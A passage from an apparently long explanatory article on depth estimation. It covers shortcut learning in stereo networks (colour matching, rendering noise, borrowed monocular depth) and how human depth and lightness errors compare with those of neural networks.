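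Suppose there are only two candidates, 20 and 30 pixels, and the network has learned that bright points are near. For a bright point, it lowers the cost of the 30-pixel candidate by 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Cost of 20 px | Cost of 30 px | Estimate without the rule | Estimate with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured surface, true disparity 20 | 0 | 6 | 20.02 | 20.07 |
| Blank surface | 0 | 0 | 25.00 | 27.31 |

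With the camera from the tree images described earlier, the rule makes the textured surface appear about 1 centimetre closer in the depth estimate and the blank one about 30 centimetres closer. A stereo network could therefore have a brightness rule that barely affects its depth estimates wherever matching works.

Stereo networks are less accurate at points that only one camera sees. Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024), in *Stereo Anywhere*, tested RAFT-Stereo on Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes. Its disparity was wrong by more than 2 pixels for 8% of the points visible to both cameras and 29% of the points visible to only one. Guessing disparity from brightness could contribute to the errors on points visible to only one camera, but so could any other bad way of guessing.

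### Matching by raw colour

Stereo networks usually learn from synthetic images, because a renderer supplies the exact disparity. The renderer also tends to give a point almost the same colour in both views. Real cameras differ in exposure and colour response, and a shiny surface can look different from two positions. In *Achieving Domain Robustness in Stereo Matching Networks by Removing Shortcut Learning*, Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021) compared matching pixels in several datasets and found larger colour differences in real pairs than in synthetic ones. They argued that networks trained on synthetic pairs learn to match identical colours, a shortcut that fails on real photographs.

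To remove the shortcut, they changed the colours of each training view separately. They multiplied brightness by a random factor between 0.4 and 2.0, and contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. They also recoloured a few random patches in one view and added grain to them. They then tested two networks on KITTI's real driving scenes without training them on real images. The table shows the percentage of pixels with a disparity error above 3 pixels.

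| Synthetic training images | PSMNet | GwcNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.0 | 11.3 |
| Random patches | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Separate colour changes | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Both | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Semi-global matching, an older algorithm that uses no neural network or training, scored 7.6% on the same scenes. Without the colour changes, PSMNet did much worse than semi-global matching.

The improvement doesn't prove that the networks had been matching raw colour, because more varied training images might have helped anyway. Making the same random changes to both views would be a useful control, since it adds variety but keeps the colours of matching points alike. The starting error is also uncertain. Bartolomei and colleagues report only 6.8% for PSMNet on KITTI after training on synthetic images alone, so other details of the training or testing must matter greatly.

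Chuah and colleagues say that the random patches teach the network to use monocular cues from whichever view is intact, which helps when an object is partly hidden. This makes the network rely less on exact colour matches and more on monocular cues, and a possible side effect is that it learns to link brightness with distance.

### What happens when the colours change

The follow-up paper, *ITSA* (Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2022), tested for the colour shortcut more directly. It trained three networks on SceneFlow, a large synthetic dataset, and altered the colours of the test images. Geometry and style stayed the same, so any extra error came from the colour change. The table gives the mean disparity error in pixels.

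| Test images | PSMNet | GwcNet | CFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Colours changed separately in each view | 13.98 | 3.13 | 1.34 |
| Left view in greyscale | 37.68 | 8.41 | 1.32 |
| Right view in greyscale | 9.82 | 2.25 | 1.09 |

Of the three networks, only CFNet was trained with separate colour changes, and its performance hardly dropped. Its architecture also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

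PSMNet's error was almost four times as large when the left view lost its colour as when the right view did. If the network only compared colours between views, the two errors should be similar. The network predicts disparity for the left view, and Chuah and colleagues conclude that the networks rely too much on that view's local colour and texture. This is the best sign in these experiments that a stereo network uses one image for more than matching. It is not evidence of a dark-is-deep rule, because a greyscale image keeps its pattern of light and dark, and the researchers report only the size of the errors. The colour changes do alter brightness, but differently in each view, so they disturb matching as well.

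### Penalising sensitive features

Separate colour changes work only against a shortcut that somebody has already identified. ITSA is meant to discourage shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first. It assumes that shortcut features change a lot when the image changes slightly, and it penalises this sensitivity during training.

For an image x with features z, the method makes a slightly altered copy,

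x* = x + ε × ∇z / ‖∇z‖,

where ∇z is the gradient, the direction in pixel values that changes the features fastest, and ε is the size of the step. It then computes the features z* of the copy and adds the difference to the training loss:

loss = disparity error + (λ/2) × (‖z_L − z_L*‖ + ‖z_R − z_R*‖).

L and R are the left and right views. Chuah and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and λ to 0.1. The difference is a proxy for Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the features are to the input but would take a lot of computation to minimise directly.

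A feature equal to 3 × red + 4 × green has gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so the altered copy adds 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3 to red and 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4 to green. The feature changes by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. Halving both weights would halve that change. A feature keeps large weights through training only if it reduces the disparity error enough to outweigh the penalty for its sensitivity.

The penalty applies to useful and harmful sensitivity alike. If brightness helps predict disparity on the synthetic images, the network can still reduce its disparity error by using it.

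ITSA lowered PSMNet's share of bad pixels on KITTI from 29.3% to 5.8%. Training on the altered copies without the penalty lowered it to 8.6%, so most of the gain came from the more varied images. The simpler colour changes and patches of 2021 did slightly better, reaching 4.3% with the same network trained on SceneFlow. ITSA's advantage is that it can be used without knowing the shortcut beforehand.

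The method also helped at night. GwcNet had 25.3% bad pixels on night scenes after additional training on KITTI's daytime images, compared with 9.4% after training on synthetic images with ITSA. In sunny scenes the KITTI-trained network did better, with 3.1% compared with 4.4% for ITSA. The researchers attribute many of the remaining large errors to too little light, lens flare and reflections from wet ground. As with monocular models at night, the size of the errors does not show whether either network placed dark surfaces too far away.

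Later designs largely address the colour shortcut. Colour changes are now a standard part of training, and RAFT-Stereo compares features by a similarity score instead of joining them. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025) report in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images of Specular and Transparent Surfaces* that RAFT-Stereo's approach of repeatedly updating the disparity map became the most popular. The first general-purpose stereo models then performed even better on unfamiliar scenes. When trained only on synthetic data, RAFT-Stereo has 5.4% bad pixels on KITTI and Stereo Anywhere has 3.9%.

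### Noise that agrees between the views

Newer synthetic images may contain a different unintended cue. Many renderers now use path tracing, which estimates each pixel's brightness by averaging randomly chosen paths of light. *Independent Samples, Correlated Variance* (Lin, 2026) shows that the noise in the two views is independent, because each view uses different random paths, but that the strength of the noise is correlated between them.

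At the edge of a soft shadow, for example, about half the random paths reach the lamp and half don't. If each path contributes either 0 or 1, the average of 512 paths varies by about 0.5/√512, or 2% of full brightness. At a fully lit point nearby, every path contributes 1, so the average doesn't vary. The edge of the shadow is therefore grainier than its surroundings in both views.

Lin rendered 20 indoor scenes 30 times from each camera and measured how much each pixel varied. The variances in the two views had a correlation of 0.754 when the right image was shifted by the true disparity, and 0.360 without the shift. Five of the scenes gave similar results in another renderer, with correlations of 0.743 with the shift and 0.159 without it. The noise itself had almost exactly zero correlation between matching points.

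A small network could match points from the variance alone. Given a patch from the left variance map, it had to choose between the true match on the right and a decoy 1 to 8 pixels away. It chose correctly 78.8% of the time on new scenes, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) when Lin shuffled blocks of the noise to break the alignment.

But those variance maps came from 30 renders, and a stereo network normally receives only one. Only one of six training runs learned anything from the noise in a single render alone, and it reached 54.8%. With complete images, breaking the alignment lowered accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points. A control network trained on shuffled noise lost 0.9 points, so about 2.4 points are attributable to the noise cue. The effect is small but appeared in all six test scenes.

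Lin does not call rendering noise a shortcut, because the experiments do not measure whether the cue harms performance on real photographs. The cue can't explain the failures of PSMNet and GwcNet, since SceneFlow's renderer did not use path tracing, but it could matter for networks trained on newer datasets. In a real camera, the strength of the noise depends mainly on how bright the pixel is, so it gives a network little information beyond the brightness itself. A network that had learned to match by rendering noise would therefore lose that help on real photographs. Removing noise from the training images would remove the cue, but Lin cites work in which rendering noise improved results on KITTI.

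### Random dots

Random-dot stereograms remove every single-image cue if the brightness of the dots is also random. Each image alone looks like noise, with no perspective, shading or recognisable objects. *NeuralMagicEye* (2020) recounts that Julesz and colleagues invented these stereograms and used them to show that people can see depth from disparity alone. A network that recovers the hidden surface from such a pair must be matching the two views.

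Zhong and colleagues made 2,000 random-dot pairs, 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. Their network, which computes a matching cost for each candidate disparity, had a disparity error of more than 3 pixels at 2.9% of pixels. For MADNet, a fast network that they describe as predicting disparity mainly from context, the figure was 98.3%. They also report that an early network called DispNet fails such tests, while networks that build a full cost volume pass easily.

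The comparison with MADNet was uneven. Zhong and colleagues trained their own network on the true disparities of the dot images, whereas MADNet learned from how well one view reconstructed the other. With random dots, a disparity error of five dots fits about as badly as one of twenty, so the reconstruction error gives little indication of which way to adjust. This weak training signal may partly explain MADNet's failure.

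Passing the dot test is also less informative if the network was trained on dots. It shows that the network can learn to match when no other cue works, but not that it relied on matching when it learned from ordinary images. A stricter test would show the dots to a network trained only on ordinary scenes.

The usual dot stereograms cannot reveal whether a network uses brightness to judge depth, because the dots' brightness is unrelated to their depth. *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth* tested a small network on stereograms with bright dots, dark dots or a mixture. It checked that differences in average luminance did not explain the results, but that check does not test whether the network judged brighter dots to be nearer. None of the stereo studies described here directly tests for a bias toward inferring distance from luminance, and a brief search found no other study that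 does.

The displays that Hibbard and colleagues showed to people would suit such a test. If the disparities are the same, a network that relies only on matching should return the same depths whether the nearer dots are brighter or darker. The experimenter could then replace the dots on part of the surface with smooth shading, to see whether the network starts to rely on brightness when matching becomes difficult.

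The signed test for photographs would also work on stereo pairs if each scene point received the same change in both views. For example, a point at column 400 in the left image with a disparity of 30 appears at column 370 in the right image, so both pixels would need to be brightened by the same 10%. If the changes differed, the edit would mainly test whether the network can match different colours. Results for textured, blank and hidden regions should be reported separately, because an average could conceal a large bias on blank walls.

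### Borrowing depth from a monocular model

Many recent stereo networks contain a monocular depth model. One reason is that on glass and mirrors, matching finds the objects seen through or reflected in the surface instead of the surface itself. In the stereo competition described by Zama Ramirez and colleagues, even the best entry was wrong by more than 2 pixels at 42.5% of the pixels on transparent and mirrored surfaces, although 2 pixels is a strict limit for 12-megapixel images. A monocular model may recognise a window or a mirror and place it correctly, but it may also bring its own errors, including any that come from brightness. *Rethinking Monocular Depth Embedding for Generalized Stereo Matching* (2026) is a recent study of how best to combine monocular depth with stereo matching.

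Illusions on flat surfaces can show whether stereo networks make the same errors as monocular ones. Yao, Liu and colleagues built a large dataset of paintings, printed pictures, screens and mirrors that appear to have depth in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025). They tested models on 617 real stereo frames with depth measured by a laser-based camera. The frames show paintings, pictures and screens, but not mirrors.

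| Model | Input | Mean disparity error (px) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.81 |
| Depth Pro, aligned to the true depth | One image | 4.36 |
| DUSt3R | Several images | 6.74 |
| VGGT | Several images | 6.16 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.62 |
| Yao and colleagues' combined model | Stereo pair | 1.77 |

DUSt3R and VGGT, general models that reconstruct a scene from several photographs, did no better than the best monocular models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong monocular bias. If they are right, a network given more views may still not use them to check the depth it infers from a single image. But these models also have to estimate the camera positions, which a calibrated stereo pair supplies, so some of their error may come from that step.

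RAFT-Stereo's low error is evidence that ordinary stereo handles textured illusions well. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the results the same way, because a painted texture looks consistent from both cameras. However, Yao and colleagues describe training models further on their illusion images before testing, and these models may include the stereo networks in the table.

Most of that training set has the same weakness as older synthetic data. Yao and colleagues used single frames from web videos as the left views and shifted their pixels to make the right views. Matching points therefore have identical colours, except in areas that software had to fill in. Unless training changes the colours of each view separately, it again rewards a network for matching raw colour.

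The advantage disappeared on transparent objects. For such objects in another dataset, Booster, RAFT-Stereo's mean error was 9.6 pixels, compared with 7.2 for Depth Anything V2 and 7.3 for the combined model. Accuracy also depended on how the monocular and stereo maps were combined. Merging them at the end left 70% of transparent pixels wrong by more than 2 pixels, while feeding the monocular map into every update of the stereo estimate left 82% wrong. Using a vision-language model to judge which map to trust in each region lowered the figure to 57%.

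### Whether the errors come along

Bartolomei and colleagues built the MonoTrap dataset to test whether their combined model, Stereo Anywhere, would follow incorrect monocular estimates. It contains 26 scenes with flat patterns that imitate transparent surfaces or holes in walls and floors. Depth Anything V2, which supplies the monocular estimates in Stereo Anywhere, had an AbsRel of 53.5% on these scenes. Fitting its scale and shift with a method that ignores outliers reduced this to 27.9%. RAFT-Stereo had an AbsRel of 5.0% and Stereo Anywhere 3.5%, so on average the combined model did not reproduce the monocular model's errors.

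Stereo Anywhere runs Depth Anything V2 on each view separately and builds a second cost volume by comparing the surface directions in the two depth maps. In RAFT-Stereo, the refinement stage also receives features from the left photograph. Stereo Anywhere replaces that photograph with the monocular depth map and uses a rescaled copy of the map as its first estimate of disparity. Brightness can therefore influence refinement through its effect on the depth map, and matching has to correct any resulting errors.

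During training, the researchers randomly corrupted part of one cost volume or the other so that the network would learn when to rely on each source. Feeding monocular depth into RAFT-Stereo's existing refinement stage without retraining raised the share of bad pixels on Middlebury from 11.2% to 15.0%. Retraining lowered it to 9.6%, and the complete model reached 7.0%. Errors on hidden points also fell, from 29% to 20%.

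MonoTrap's patterns have many points that the stereo part can match, so they do not test the case where a brightness error would be hardest to correct. An example of that case is a plain wall lit unevenly by a lamp, which has smooth light and dark areas but few distinctive points. If Depth Anything V2 predicted relief there, Stereo Anywhere would start from that relief, and the stereo images would provide little evidence to correct it. People had the same difficulty with Chen and Tyler's smooth bands, where they judged depth by brightness and largely ignored disparity.

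Stereo Anywhere's treatment of mirrors creates another risk. Where the monocular estimate seems reliable, the network can discard stereo matches that lie behind it, because those usually belong to a reflection. It estimates reliability partly from whether the monocular maps of the two views agree. But a monocular model that places a bright patch of paint too near will probably do so in both views. Suppose the patch is 100 pixels wide with a true disparity of 20, and both maps give 30. The check then uses a point 10 pixels away from the true match. For most of the patch, that point is still inside the patch and has the same wrong value, so the maps agree and the network could discard the correct match. MonoTrap's painted holes would not reveal this, because they make surfaces look too far away, and the rule discards only matches that are farther than the monocular estimate.

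## Where model errors and human errors differ

To find out how far the similarities between people and models go, researchers compare the mistakes that both make on the same photographs.

### Comparing errors point by point

Researchers mark points on a photograph, ask people how far away each one is, and read off a model's predictions at the same pixels. A depth sensor supplies the reference distances. Correlating the two sets of answers directly would reveal little, because two accurate observers agree simply by being right. Partial correlation avoids this problem. It removes the part of each set of answers that rises in a straight line with the measured depth, then correlates what remains. For two sets of answers A and B and measured depth T,

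partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AT × r_BT) / √((1 − r_AT²) × (1 − r_BT²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation.

Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, applied this to 654 indoor photographs from NYUv2. They recruited 898 people online, who estimated distances in metres for eight points per photograph, four at a time. After excluding outliers, they had 742 people and about 19 answers per point. They randomly split these people into two groups and averaged each group's answers.

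The two averages of people's answers had a correlation of 0.895 with each other and 0.674 with the measured depth. Controlling for measured depth, the partial correlation between them is (0.895 − 0.674²) / (1 − 0.674²) = 0.81, so people share most of their mistakes. Individual people agreed less, at 0.51, because their answers are noisier than the averages.

This measure captures the pattern of errors but not their size. A model that overestimated every distance by 20% would get the same score as one without that fault.

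### What people and networks get wrong indoors

People overestimated short distances and compressed long ones. The curve that best fits their answers is

judged distance = 2.37 × (measured distance)^0.543 − 0.81.

A point 2 metres away therefore seemed about 2.6 metres away, and a point 8 metres away seemed about 6.5.

Kubota and Fukiage then broke down the errors in each photograph by fitting

judged distance = a_z × (measured distance)^0.543 + a_x × p_x + a_y × p_y + b.

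The coefficient a_z stretches or squashes the scene in depth, and b moves all of it nearer or farther. The positions p_x and p_y run from −1 to 1 across and down the picture, so a_x and a_y tilt the scene sideways and vertically. The residual is whatever the formula does not capture.

The clearest distortion was vertical. The average a_y was −2.03, which means a point at the bottom of the picture seemed about 4 metres nearer than a point at the top with the same measured distance. That is a very large effect for a room, and the fit may exaggerate it. With four coefficients and only eight points, the formula would explain roughly 40% of the variation within a photograph even if the answers were random. But the coefficients reflect something real, since the values from two halves of the people correlated at 0.40 to 0.58.

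Kubota and Fukiage ran 64 depth networks on the same photographs. Most had a partial correlation with people of about 0.15 to 0.2, and the highest was about 0.4. Among the 31 networks that predict depth in metres, errors correlated at 0.42 on average between two networks and at 0.19 between a network and people. Like people, most of these 31 networks compressed long distances and placed lower points too near, but less strongly.

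Both people and networks made large errors on mirrors, windows and ceilings. Some of the shared error on mirrors and windows could come from the depth sensor, which measures such surfaces badly. If a window is 3 metres away but the sensor records 5, a person and a network that both correctly estimate 3 will appear to be wrong by 2 metres.

### Networks more accurate than people

In this indoor study, the more accurate networks had more humanlike distortions and residuals, though the link was much weaker for the overall error pattern. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness in Monocular Depth Estimators* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025) found a different relationship on the KITTI driving scenes. In the first version of that study, 890 people judged depth at 16 points in each of 328 scenes, and the researchers compared their answers with the outputs of 69 networks.

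After scale-and-shift alignment of both the human and the network answers, the networks' errors were most similar to people's at roughly human accuracy. Similarity increased as error decreased among networks less accurate than people (r = −0.56 between the logarithm of the error and similarity), but decreased with error among networks more accurate than people (r = 0.69). Without alignment, the 36 networks that output metres showed the same tendencies, but neither was statistically significant.

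An expanded version of the study had 1,847 participants for KITTI and 1,782 for NYUv2. In a conference talk, *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kubota and Fukiage (2026) reported the rise and fall on both datasets, but much more strongly on KITTI. The partial correlation between groups of people was 0.808 on NYUv2 and 0.671 on KITTI.

Kubota and Fukiage suggest that KITTI's uniformity encourages shortcuts. Its camera always sits on a car's roof and looks along a road, so a network can learn rules that work for this arrangement and little else. This is plausible, because the networks van Dijk and de Croon tested judged a car's distance by its position in the image. But the decline in similarity to human errors is weak evidence for it, because a network can hardly become more accurate than people without avoiding some of the errors people make.

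Suppose a network's depth errors are the sum of two unrelated parts, one that people share and one that they don't, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The network's errors then correlate with the shared part at 3 / √(3² + 3²) = 0.71. If better training cuts the shared part to 1 metre and leaves the other at 3, the correlation falls to 1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32. The network has lost much of a human bias, perhaps by using the same cues more accurately. The correlation would have stayed at 0.71 if both parts had shrunk by the same factor, so the fall shows that the shared part shrank proportionally more than the other.

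In one comparison, people tended to place walls, trees and vehicles too far away but judged points on the road more accurately. ZoeDepth, one of the most human-like networks, did the same more often than NeWCRFs, the most accurate one. People and both networks underestimated distances near the road's vanishing point.

A network's accuracy on one dataset does not reliably predict how human-like it is on another. In the expanded study, networks that were more accurate on KITTI tended to be slightly less human-like on NYUv2, while those more accurate on NYUv2 tended to be slightly more human-like on KITTI. The networks varied widely around both trends.

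### Looking for luminance in the errors

None of these error components can be attributed to luminance. The formula contains only measured depth and position in the picture, so an effect of brightness would end up in the residual or distort the coefficients. For example, if a window lights the left side of a room and an observer takes bright things to be near, the left side will seem too near, and this will appear in the fit as a sideways tilt.

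People agreed most on the sideways tilt coefficient, at 0.58. Kubota and Fukiage do not know why, but they suggest that people may interpret the perspective of a room in the same way. Lighting is another possible cause, which they did not test.

As a first test on their data, someone could add each point's luminance to the formula and fit one luminance coefficient across all 654 photographs, since eight points per photograph are too few to estimate another coefficient for each. A negative coefficient would mean that brighter points seemed nearer than their measured depth and position predict. Fitting the same formula to each network's predictions would show whether the network's coefficient was larger or smaller than the human one.

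Such a test would mostly compare different objects, because eight random points in a room seldom fall on the same cushion or curtain. A coefficient near zero would therefore not rule out a dark-is-deep rule. A better test would place several points on each surface.

### Brief glimpses of outdoor scenes

In *Depth estimation in real-world scenes*, Trescakova, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested people on the Southampton-York natural scenes. Participants saw each picture for 17 to 267 milliseconds, with crosshairs marking two places. They chose the farther place, then used a slider to give the nearer distance as a percentage of the farther one.

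People consistently judged the higher crosshair to be farther away, which agrees with the vertical bias in Kubota and Fukiage's indoor data. This rule works well on level ground, but it fails for an overhanging branch, which appears high in the picture and may be closer than the grass below it.

Two of the experiments also used greyscale and colour-inverted pictures, and colour had only a marginal effect. Greyscale preserves luminance, so the greyscale result does not show that people ignored brightness. The inversion used CIELUV, a colour system that stores lightness separately from hue and saturation. Inverting only the colour values would turn a red door green but leave it equally light, while inverting lightness too would make a dark hollow bright, a much more relevant test. The published abstract does not specify which values the researchers inverted.

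In the outdoor study, deep networks trained on other datasets were less accurate than people, especially when height in the picture was not a useful cue and when people had longer to look. But in Kubota and Fukiage's indoor study, nearly all the networks trained on NYUv2 had lower errors than people. The tasks differ, and people may be good at comparing two distances even if they are poor at estimating either one in metres. The indoor networks also had the advantage of training on similar rooms. The outdoor study's abstract does not name its networks, so its result may not apply to the best current models.

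### Edges in small patches

*Local depth edge detection in humans and deep neural networks* (Ehinger, Adams and colleagues, 2017) offers the most direct link between human errors and luminance. In the study, eight people and a small network classified edges as depth edges or non-depth edges, such as those of paint or shadow. The 800 test patches came from the Southampton-York scenes, and each patch was centred on an edge and 8 to 32 pixels wide.

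The correct answers came from laser measurements. An edge counted as a depth edge if the difference between the distances to its two sides, divided by their sum, was more than 0.1. If the nearer side was 10 metres away, the farther side had to be more than about 12.2 metres away.

The network classified 83% of edges correctly in the smallest patches and 86% in the largest, and people did worse at every size. It had trained on 200,000 labelled edges, while each person practised on 80. People also saw the patches on a flat screen at low resolution, so the study does not show that the network would do better in a real landscape.

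Because accuracy differed, Ehinger and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected by chance, given each observer's accuracy on each kind of edge. People generally still agreed more with each other than with the network.

The researchers then tried to predict people's and the network's answers from simple properties of each edge. Luminance contrast, the difference in brightness across the edge divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, predicted people's answers better than the network's. People were more likely than the network to mistake high-contrast ground textures for depth edges. The network more often labelled dense foliage as a depth edge, probably because it relied on colours and textures that change with height in the scene.

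In this task, brightness misled people more easily than it misled the network. People's errors were about where they saw a change in depth, not which side they saw as nearer, so they aren't evidence of a stronger dark-is-deep rule. The edge's actual height in the scene, which neither people nor the network could see, would have identified 78% of edges correctly, compared with 66% for luminance contrast alone.

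### Telling paint from light

Judging depth from brightness requires working out how much of the brightness comes from the illumination and how much from the surface's reflectance. Lightness constancy is the ability to judge reflectance correctly when the illumination changes. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared this ability in people and a neural network in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*.

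Their rendered scenes contained two cubes with a grey patch on top of each. A large sphere shaded one cube from a lamp, and the other cube stood in the light. Observers adjusted the lit patch until its shade of grey seemed to match that of the shaded patch. The researchers scored the result with the Thouless ratio,

τ = (log r_m − log r_0) / (log r_1 − log r_0),

where r_1 is the reflectance of the shaded patch, r_m is the observer's setting, and r_0 is the setting that would make the two patches equally luminous. A perfect match of reflectance scores 1, and a match of luminance scores 0.

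Suppose the shaded patch has a reflectance of 0.40 and the lit patch receives four times as much light. The two patches would then have equal luminance if the lit patch had a reflectance of 0.10. An observer who chose 0.20 would score log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

The seven people in the analysis averaged 0.32 (the paper gives 0.38 elsewhere), and the network averaged 0.79. In the example, these scores correspond to settings of about 0.16 and 0.30. People scored low partly because they viewed simple matte scenes on a flat display, while the network had trained on about 121,000 similar scenes.

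Flachot and colleagues then removed one cue at a time. When they made the contrast between each patch and its cube useless for the task, people's score fell to 0.09, but the network's did not change significantly. When they removed the shadows on the floor, the network did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Several people said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the shadows were missing.

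Both strategies can fail. Comparing a patch with its surroundings works when both receive the same light, but fails when the surroundings have different paint. Using shadows works when the picture shows them, but when an image contained a bright area with no visible sign of a lamp, the network made large errors because it predicted paler material instead of stronger light.

The study did not test depth, and a depth network may never estimate reflectance separately. But the same confusion could cause depth errors in any system that reads shading or darkness as shape. Suppose a wall has a painted stripe 10 centimetres wide that reflects 45% as much light as the rest. A system that treats the paint as uniform would have to explain the difference as the stripe receiving only 45% of the light. It would then infer a groove 10 centimetres deep, using the earlier formula for a crack under an open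 sky. If it correctly attributed half the difference (on a logarithmic scale) to paint, it would still infer a groove about 5.5 centimetres deep.

The opposite mistake, taking a difference in light for a difference in material, hides real depth. A system that took the darkness of a groove for dark paint would have no reason, based on luminance, to infer a groove. The network made this kind of mistake with the unexplained bright area.

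### Rendering noise as a clue to illumination

Flachot and colleagues normally used a renderer that produces no random noise. In another experiment, they trained the network on images from a ray tracer, in which shaded areas are grainier than well-lit ones. A network can use this grain to estimate illumination without modeling the lamp or its shadows.

The network scored 0.97 when trained and tested on such images. Removing the floor shadows lowered the score only to 0.95, and removing both shading and shadows lowered it to 0.78. When only the two patches kept their original lighting, the network scored 0.07, slightly but significantly above zero. The grain within the patches alone therefore helped little, and the network probably also used grain on the cubes and walls. People gained nothing from the noise, scoring 0.29 with all cues present and 0.00 with only the patches left.

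An earlier report, *Deep learning models for lightness constancy can exploit both natural lighting cues* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2024), also tested networks on images from other renderers. Those trained on noisy images did worst on noise-free ones, as one would expect if they had come to depend on the noise.

Depth networks trained on ray-traced scenes could learn to treat the grain from rendering noise as a sign of shade, and shade as a sign of a hollow. Lin's stereo experiments did not measure whether rendering noise did any harm, and no experiment described here has tested this possibility. A simple test would be to render the same scenes with and without visible noise and check whether the predicted depth of the hollows changes.

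### Whether people have the better assumptions

People's errors are systematic too. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) gives the Ponzo illusion as an example, in which two equal bars seem to differ in length because they lie between converging lines. Like a network's shortcut, the rules behind such illusions, including those for shading, usually work but fail under certain conditions.

A systematic error can come from a good assumption. In *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, Kim and Burge (2018) asked three observers, two of them the authors, to judge tilt, the direction in which a surface slopes away. The observers looked with both eyes at 3,600 small patches taken from stereo photographs of natural scenes. When the true tilt was 60 degrees, their most common answers were 0 and 90, the directions typical of tree trunks and level ground. With flat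 artificial textures, they showed almost no bias.

Kim and Burge also built an estimator from a database of natural scenes with measured depth. For each combination of gradients in luminance, texture and disparity, it returned the average true tilt in the database. It reproduced much of the human error pattern, although they had not fitted it to human answers. People's biased answers may therefore be close to the best possible guesses from ambiguous images. The result concerns tilt rather than distance, and doesn't isolate the contribution of luminance.

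The same reasoning can explain why observers compress distances. Suppose objects in a set of rooms are 3 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an observer's measurements have random errors of the same size. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate lies halfway between the measurement and the average, so a measurement of 5 metres should give an estimate of 4. An observer who reported 5 would be less biased but would make larger errors on average.

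This defence applies equally to networks, since giving some weight to brightness also lowered the average error on familiar images in the two-cue calculation. The comparison therefore depends on how well an assumption works when the scene changes, and whether the observer can stop relying on it. People have some advantage in this respect, since they seem to discount brightness when it conflicts with clear disparity, and experience can change their assumption that light comes from above. But people also followed luminance contrast more than the edge network did, and their lightness constancy was weaker than that of a network tested in the scenes it was trained for.

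Some apparent human errors come from the tests. In the expanded study by Kubota and Fukiage, people viewed NYUv2 pictures 9.6 centimetres wide from 60 centimetres away. The camera's field of view was roughly 60 degrees, so a viewer would need to be only about 8 centimetres from the screen to see the room at its original angular size. At 60 centimetres, objects in the room look much smaller, which could make them seem farther away.

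Making a network more human-like may remove some errors and introduce others. Kubota and Fukiage point out that nobody has established that greater similarity to people makes depth networks more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. A robot that copied people's average indoor judgements would place a wall 8 metres away at 6.5 metres and a table 2 metres away at 2.6 metres. It could drive into the table because it overestimated the distance left to stop.
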